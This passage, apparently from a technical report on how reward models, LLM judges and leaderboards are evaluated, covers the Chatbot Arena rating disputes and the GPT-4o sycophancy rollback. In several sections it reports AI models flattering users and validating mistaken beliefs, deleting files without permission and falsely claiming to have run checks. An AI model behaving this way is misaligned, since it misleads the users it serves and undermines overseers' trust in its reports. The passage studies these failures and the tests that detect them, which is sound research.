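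Lai and colleagues defined a fidelity score as the share of all pairs in which the judge makes the right choice for the right reason. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched its main point. On a sample of 53 items, Gemini's verdicts agreed closely with human annotators' verdicts. The team also trained judges, rewarding some for correct choices alone and others only when both the choice and the explanation were correct.

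The paper then compares each judge's scores with how the policy trained with that judge performed on average across eight benchmarks. It does not give the number of judges, but its published figures match a set of seven. All seven were used to train policies from the same Qwen3-8B model. The last two columns leave out RRM-32B and use the paper's scores for the other six.

| Test of the judge | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
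|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Across all seven judges, fidelity was an excellent predictor of the trained model's performance and accuracy was a poor one. Most of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, accuracy does much better, though fidelity is still ahead on all three tests. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A developer would want to predict such a collapse before training, and only the fidelity score signaled it. But one case is not enough to show that fidelity would catch the next collapse. Two of the seven judges were also trained to give explanations like Gemini's, which directly raises their fidelity scores.

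### How the correlations fit together

The results look contradictory only if accuracy has a single, fixed relationship with downstream performance. The table lists the studies with their sample sizes.

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Measure of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 sampling | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
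| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Crowd votes | 0.77 on votes, negative on RewardBench |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | Best-of-N sampling | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.64 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of four policies | RLOO | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative |
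| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | ArmoRM | −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Plateau above a low score |

Part of the pattern comes from how each method uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling needs only the right order, and it draws responses from the unchanged policy, so even best-of-16 sampling has a KL distance of only 1.8 from that policy. PPO and RLOO also depend on the gaps between scores, and they move the policy toward responses that no benchmark contains. Benchmark results therefore correlate most strongly with best-of-N results, because best-of-N sampling is the use most similar to the benchmark test. Checking a benchmark only with best-of-N sampling, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) did for *PRMB*, a test for counseling dialogues, may give little evidence about how well it predicts training results.

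Correlations are also lower when the reward models being compared are similar in accuracy. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, while the accuracy of Lai and colleagues' seven judges on HelpSteer3 varied only from 72.9% to 76.3%. If accuracy and downstream performance had a correlation of 0.87 across a broad set of reward models, the correlation would be about 0.40 in a group whose accuracy varied only a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the trend. Accuracy can therefore be good for identifying bad reward models but poor for choosing among the best ones, which is the choice a leaderboard encourages.

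The test pairs also have to resemble the intended use. Frick and colleagues found that, across the same nine reward models, accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena correlated positively with the trained policies' performance, while accuracy on RewardBench correlated negatively. The policies were also compared on Chatbot Arena, whereas many of RewardBench's pairs contain deliberate errors that a policy would rarely make on its own.

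Finally, chance could explain some of the disagreement. With seven judges, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9, a range that includes most of the other results in the table.

A developer can use a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 to rule out weak reward models with little compute. Choosing among the rest requires testing them with the developer's own policy. The developer can check whether each reward model correctly ranks the policy's responses to the training prompts and gives them clearly different scores. A short training run, judged by people or by another measure independent of the reward model, can reveal errors that appear only once the policy starts to change.

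## Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of human votes

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote, and researchers often check reward models and LLM judges against it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. AI companies advertise their places on its leaderboard, and Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that its scores now influenced billions of dollars of investment.

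### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt and sees responses from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one response or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. The first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which change after every vote and so depend on the order of the votes. The operators then switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. The formula is the same one that developers use to train reward models, on a different scale:

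P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a gap of 174 rating points.

| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A 10-point lead can move a model up several places, but a user who switched to it would hardly notice the difference.

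The formula can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 100 points above B and 200 above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

Each rating is an estimate. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

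### Style control

Voters, like LLM judges, tend to favor long responses with a lot of formatting. Since 2024 the operators have offered a correction called style control, which adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, a simplified version is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ_A − θ_B + γ × d

Here θ_A and θ_B are the models' strengths apart from style, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The relative difference in length, d, is the length of A's response minus the length of B's, divided by their sum. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. A regression estimates the strengths and style effects from the votes, and the leaderboard ranks the models by their θ values. Style control uses one γ for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length effect for each.

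For example, suppose A and B are equally strong, A's response has 600 tokens, B's has 400, and γ is 1. Then d is 0.2 and A wins 55% of the time. If every comparison were like this, A would have a 35-point lead without style control and no lead with it.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. They left the style correction off the search leaderboard while they studied the difference.

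Arena now corrects other biases in the same way. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favored the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In the launch post, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, but developers who downloaded Maverick received a different one.

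After users noticed the difference, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the ranked model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site, where it placed 32nd, behind models many months old. Meta described the ranked model as a chat-optimized variant, one of many it had experimented with. It also denied a rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

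The score of 1417 was a real result for the experimental version, but developers could learn little from it about the model they could use. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and competes with Arena, reports that when the experimental version was asked what time it was, it gave several bulleted options with bold text and emojis and never answered the question. Style control would adjust for the bullets and bold text, but not for the emojis or a chatty tone. Surge also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if the votes were random, but this figure depends on Surge's own judgment of which responses were better.

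### Testing in private and publishing the best score

Companies often test models on the site under code names before release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit". By April 2025, Arena had hosted more than 300 such tests and about 400 public models. A company sees the scores of all its variants, but the public sees only the scores of those it releases.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how this practice affects the ranking. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had developed them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's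 release, and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on the separate image leaderboard. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who developed it.

A company can gain from this even if every vote is honest. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will score above their true rating by luck. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten ratings will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or about 15 points. The same calculation gives 6 points for two variants, 20 for 27 and 22 for 50.

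New votes reduce this bias. If the company chose its variant after 1,200 votes, the 15-point overstatement falls to about 8 points after 1,200 more votes and to 1.5 points after 10,800 more. The bias would disappear if the leaderboard counted only votes cast after the choice.

Real variants also differ in quality, so private testing can help a company find one that voters truly prefer, and that gain remains as new votes come in.

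Singh and colleagues tested both effects on the site.

- They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise.
- They submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The difference is slightly more than two standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

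The paper's simulation gives much larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. For the best variant to score that far above the average, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Noise alone would not produce that much spread after a few thousand votes, so voters would have to like some variants considerably more than others.

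### Unequal data and removed models

A company whose model runs on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to the model. A developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from its model's comparisons. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may not have released the training data or code.)

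Much of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Testing private variants also gave companies more data. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To measure how much training on this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three different mixtures of training examples. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, whose prompts also come from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

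| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Singh and colleagues concluded from the slight fall on MMLU that the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. The MMLU result doesn't establish this, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would not detect a general improvement in answering open-ended requests. Still, a company with more Arena data clearly has an advantage on Arena-style prompts, and the team did not tune its training settings to increase the gain.

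Removing models can also distort the ratings. In the audit, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, but the operators listed only 47 as retired. The rates were fairly close across model types, at 88% for open-weight models, 89% for fully open-source ones and 80% for proprietary ones, although Singh and colleagues call open models far more likely to disappear.

A retired model keeps a rating based on older prompts while the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Prompts shifted from the first task to the second, and removing D halfway through changed the final ranking, even among the models that stayed. Models B and C ranked too high, and A and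 D too low.

Another simulation left so few matchups between groups of models that the formula could no longer rank the models reliably. The simulations show that both problems are possible, but not how much either affected the real leaderboard.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's operators answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table lists their main objections and how valid each one is.

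| Claim | LMArena's reply | Does the objection survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Open models receive little of the data | The writeup's figure of 8.8% leaves out models such as Llama; the correct figure is 40.9% | Mostly a matter of definition. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Yes, on the size. The bias still exists until enough new votes arrive. |
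| Identical copies can get different scores | The confidence intervals overlap | Yes, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from exactly this noise. |
| An unstated policy favors certain companies | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any provider can test as many variants as capacity allows | Partly. Access was open in principle, but few developers used it. |
| Arena data can raise performance by 112% | The test was Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge and no human votes | Yes, for the number. |
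| The site shows some companies' models more often | It shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users | No. This explains the difference in data but does not remove it. |

LMArena's estimate of 11 points is plausible. If 50 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes, giving a standard error of 6 points, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average. A bias of this size could change the order of closely matched models, but it could not have lifted a mediocre model to the top.

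The operators also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the developer releases the variant it tested and wants to please people like Arena's voters. Meta did not release the Maverick variant that ranked second, so Meta's users did not benefit from it.

On access, LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues submitted some of Cohere's variants for their own study, and Cohere had never tested privately before then. Singh and colleagues also found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every provider could test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

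More recent evidence supports the claim that training on Arena data improves Arena rankings. In October 2026, Arena reported training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rewards based on written criteria. One, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard, which is based on human votes. This shows that a developer with enough of this data can train a model to rank much higher, but it does not confirm the 112% figure, because the experiment concerned images and used more than votes.

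Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit each provider to about three at a time. LMArena agreed to neither. It said that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. According to its changelog, it introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for models that had been tested anonymously. The tag stays until enough people have voted after the public release. This addresses scores that are high by luck, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tried.

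### A company that sells evaluations to the labs it ranks

The project became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 dispute. In September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that customers pay by usage and that annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

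Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Those companies want high ratings, but the public ranking is useful only if Arena is willing to publish low ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identifies decisions that could favor a large customer without anyone altering a vote, such as how often to show a model or when to retire it. Its data predates the paid service, so it is not evidence that payment affects the ranking.

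Outsiders can check Arena's ranking calculation using the code it released in December 2025, the full leaderboard history it released in April 2026, and the fraction of its votes that it publishes. Selective reporting is harder to check for because the public datasets leave out comparisons that involve private models, as Singh and colleagues found.

The best argument for a live leaderboard is that visitors keep writing new prompts, so developers cannot memorize the test. Singh and colleagues' own figures mostly support this. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. This turnover protects the leaderboard from ordinary contamination much better than a fixed set of 500 or 805 prompts would.

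New prompts give less protection against a model that has learned what Arena's visitors usually ask and what they like. The site's users include many software developers, and its prompts had a limit of 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A model developer can prepare for this audience without seeing future prompts. New prompts also don't address the conflict of interest, which concerns the operators' decisions.

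### Measures beyond preference votes

Voters often can't tell whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard based on both factual accuracy and preference. Agent Arena, which opened in June, covers longer tasks in which a model writes code, searches the web or edits files. Arena counted 160,480 such tasks in one week. Agent Arena's leaderboard uses signs of success or failure in users' behavior, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or asking the model to try again, rather than votes alone.

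These measures need careful definitions too. Agent Arena's "steerability" score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score 80%, while a model that made one mistake and failed to fix it would score 0%, although the second caused far less trouble. According to the changelog, Arena changed the score in September 2026 to cover every response it could judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts. Two weeks later it corrected a similar flaw in its measure of command-line errors, which had ignored sessions without errors.

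The Alignment Index, from October 2026, measures failures that a user might not notice when voting. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, looking for unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. Newer models did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks.

Arena is also automating some of its judgments. An LLM judge now decides which command-line calls count as failures. A system called AutoEval replaces the voters with a reward model, though Arena still computes ratings from its choices in the same way. This may work for a leaderboard, because Preference Proxy Evaluations showed that a reward model can rank finished models well even if it is often wrong about single pairs. But a company that tests many variants against the same reward model could choose the one that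 benefits most from its errors. Extra votes from that reward model would repeat the errors, so they would not reduce the bias as new human votes do.

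## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what standard tests leave out

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the users who tried it in advance had liked it.

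### How the update reached users

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training and the tests.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

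OpenAI has not published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal has only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B trial, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behavior with everyone else's. But some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems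 such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to this version than to the alternatives. The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because it restored a March version that Sam Altman, the chief executive, included among the updates he called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

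### A missing test and an overridden warning

OpenAI had no release test that could detect the update's sycophancy. The A/B trial could not detect it either, because it measured whether users liked the responses, and the new reward had trained the model to give responses users liked. A suitable test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

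The decision to release the update anyway was a separate failure. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a discussion channel about it, apparently before the release. In either case, testers whose job was to catch what the metrics missed had noticed something wrong, and the company gave the metrics more weight. A sycophancy score might have made the warning harder to dismiss, though managers could have overruled that too. The objection that the model felt "slightly off" was also vague, and OpenAI has not said how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well.

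To address both failures, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline tests and user trials. It also said it would block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. Neither account describes the new sycophancy tests or gives the score that would block a release.

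The public benchmarks would not have helped much in detecting the sycophancy. None of RewardBench 2's six domains covers it, and Chatbot Arena's votes, like thumbs-up ratings, record which responses users liked.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests of sycophancy: an opinion test from 2022, SycEval from 2025, and ELEPHANT, which *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) added another, SycoDrift, in October 2026.

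| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion test | Describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports | Choosing the user's position |
| SycEval | Disputes a correct answer, with increasing force | Switching to a wrong answer |
| ELEPHANT | Asks for personal advice or describes a conflict | Comforting without criticism, hedging, accepting a doubtful premise or excusing bad conduct |
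| SycoDrift | Makes a claim that is wrong, disputed or impossible to verify | Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction |

Advice rarely has a single right answer, so Cheng and colleagues compared models with people who had answered the same questions. Across eight models, an average of 76% of responses offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human responses, and 90% accepted the user's framing, compared with 60%. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 42% of the time.

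A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model tested on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic tested on SycEval. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. A developer who ran only SycEval, which uses questions with known answers, could have approved a model that excuses its users' bad behavior.

Another problem with counting agreement is that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. SycoDrift therefore labels each of its 3,298 prompts by how well founded the user's claim is. An LLM judge rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then combines the rating with the label to decide whether any agreement was inappropriate. The judge matched the majority of three human labelers in 92% of 299 cases.

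Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites evidence that models respond differently when a user phrases the same belief as a question instead of a statement.

Most tests leave out users' own perceptions, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire that both people and LLM judges can use. In its studies, people associated excitement, one component of sycophancy, with good qualities in an assistant, but they did not associate obsequiousness with such qualities. Minimizing every sycophancy score could therefore remove some qualities that users reasonably value.

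### Whether preference data reward sycophancy

Many researchers assume that models become sycophantic because annotators prefer agreement. To check this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses in three datasets of human choices. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Community Alignment, one of the three datasets, contains choices by annotators in five countries.

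| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation fails. The Chatbot Arena data support that explanation better than the other two datasets do, since voters there favored agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. But the datasets differ in their prompts and instructions, so the contrast does not show that one group of people likes flattery more than another.

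Cheng and colleagues compared forms of sycophancy in preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. They found more emotional validation and more hedging in the preferred responses, but no difference in how often the two kinds of response accepted the user's framing.

A reward model that only weakly prefers agreement on average can still increase sycophancy, because optimization acts on each prompt separately. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that sycophancy rises or falls depending on whether the reward model scores agreement above correction among the responses the policy already writes. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than every correction. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 54% of the time.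 If corrections score 0.1 higher instead, it agrees 14% of the time.

To find out how common the first case is, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favored the correcting ones on the rest. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second, as the theory predicts.

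Yang and colleagues looked for the effect in finished training runs. They tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each stage with the opinion test, SycEval and ELEPHANT. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

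The 92% figure makes the effect look smaller than it was. Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, but a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The excess over that level grew by about a fifth, from 34.8 points to 42.0. The experiment is also a poor test of human preferences in particular, because GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred responses in Tülu 3's data. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the supervised data came from larger models that had themselves undergone preference training and may have passed on their sycophancy.

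LLM judges can introduce sycophancy without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness penalized responses that challenged the user's position. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on criteria for 20 such values, and on criteria for the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original values and 36.9% with their opposites. The gap was small, even though the team had picked values likely to produce one, but it was in the same direction for all 20.

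Preference training therefore does not always make a model more sycophantic. The result depends on the prompts, who judges the responses and how much their judgments count toward the reward. Thumbs-up ratings are risky because users rate answers to their own questions. A user with a mistaken belief may like an answer because it agrees with that belief, which an independent rater may not hold. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, for this reason, rewards based on people's ratings of their own conversations favor sycophancy more, but they have not tested this.

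### Whose preferences the tests record

OpenAI's first account also concedes that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. Standard benchmarks have the same problem because they give each pair of responses one correct label, even though human annotators often disagree, as they did over the HH-RLHF dialogues and the Reddit summaries. RewardBench avoids most of this disagreement by using checkable faults. This makes its scores easier to interpret, but it leaves out questions on which reasonable people want different things.

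Annotators can agree closely and still produce bad labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can bias all annotators in the same direction, which agreement checks would miss.

An average can hide a conflict between groups. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and the other 40 prefer the longer one 90% of the time. Consider two reward models, one that always chooses the shorter answer and one that infers each user's taste and is right 60% of the time.

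| Reward model | Accuracy for the 60 | Accuracy for the 40 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the shorter answer | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Infers the user's taste | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The overall scores are identical, but a policy trained on the first reward model would write short answers for everyone, including the 40 users who usually dislike them. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the pooled choices would not reveal the conflict either, because it would give the shorter answer a reward 0.32 higher, exactly as if all 100 users mildly preferred it.

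Researchers can look for such conflicts only if they know who made each choice. The international PRISM dataset links people's backgrounds to their ratings of 21 models in about 8,000 conversations. In PRISM, different groups raised different subjects, and the ranking of the models changed with the sample of participants. A leaderboard that draws its raters from one country may therefore not rank models as users elsewhere would.

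M-RewardBench, from 2024, translates RewardBench's material into 23 languages and adds a translation task. Reward models were less accurate in other languages than in English, particularly in languages with less training text, and some ranked the same two responses in the opposite order when the language changed. The labels come from the English original, so the benchmark can show that a reward model works badly in a language but not whether that language's speakers want different answers.

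### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. It has 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that addressed those points and one that avoided them. The reward model has to score the first higher.

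Human annotators rated the chosen responses between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's personal criteria, and the rejected ones at about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored lower on general quality, although Ma and colleagues describe the two as equal in that respect. On questions about society, for example, the rejected responses averaged 4.30 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the chosen ones. A reward model can therefore rank some pairs correctly without any information about the user.

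The main results suggest that this happens, because the reward models did not see the user's history. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 72–76% in the three subject areas, although it had also written the responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 84.1 on RewardBench 2, scored 67–72%. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length and common function words, reached 61–65%. Gemini's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it received the user's actual criteria, so the labels are consistent and the test is hard because that information is missing. Supplying raw histories generally made standard reward models worse. Having another model first turn the history into a list of likely criteria worked better.

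Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. An LLM judge scored the responses against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or below for two older personalized tests. The new correlations are still low, and neither is statistically significant, which would require a correlation of about 0.89 with only six reward models.

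The smallest InternLM2 reward model ranked last on the benchmark, with an average accuracy of 54%, but second in both uses. Leaving out this one model raises the best-of-16 correlation from 0.26 to 0.70. The paper's claim that benchmark accuracy is a "faithful predictor" of the trained policy needs evidence from many more reward models.

Personalization can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before each SycoDrift prompt and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Developers who train a model to suit individual users therefore have reason to test both personalization and sycophancy, since a model could improve on one by getting worse on the other.

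### The case for narrow tests

Despite their gaps, these benchmarks need not each cover everything. A narrow test takes few resources to run, and a bad score on it points to a particular fault. Its results are also easier to compare, because everyone who uses it measures the same thing. Researchers can add breadth one test at a time, as they did for sycophancy, testing first stated opinions, then disputed facts, then personal advice. A single broad score would lose some of this information. For example, averaging SycEval and ELEPHANT scores might have put Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o close together, although they failed in different ways.

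This approach works only if developers act on each result separately and somebody has already thought of the failure. Anthropic's 2022 test shows that researchers had anticipated sycophancy, so OpenAI could have added a test for it before April 2025. Other problems will be new. OpenAI accepts that its tests will not catch everything, and that subtle changes in tone or style may show up only in real use. To find new problems, developers still need people to use the model freely before release, and a rule that lets those people's objections delay the release.

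## What machine learning as a whole shows about shared benchmarks

Researchers in speech recognition, translation and image recognition have used shared benchmarks for much longer than those who train language models on human preferences. Their experience provides most of the evidence on whether shared benchmarks speed up progress and how much harm comes from using the same one for years.

### The common task method

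From about 1975 to 1986, the US government funded almost no research on speech recognition or machine translation. John Pierce, a respected engineer at Bell Labs, had argued that the field rewarded impressive theories more than working systems. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, resumed funding, it gave every team the same task and training data, and scored their systems with the same numerical measure. A government institute then tested the systems on data the teams had not seen. In speech recognition, the measure was the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of words in a correct transcript.

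In a 2011 abstract published by AAAS, a US scientific society, the linguist Mark Liberman dates this "common task" method to 1987. DARPA meant it to protect against fraud, but Liberman thinks it may have mattered more for helping newcomers enter the field and letting researchers learn from one another faster.

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, builds a general explanation of progress in AI on this experience. The argument has four steps:

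1. Shared data and an agreed metric turn a vague aim into a defined task, so a single number can compare two teams' work.
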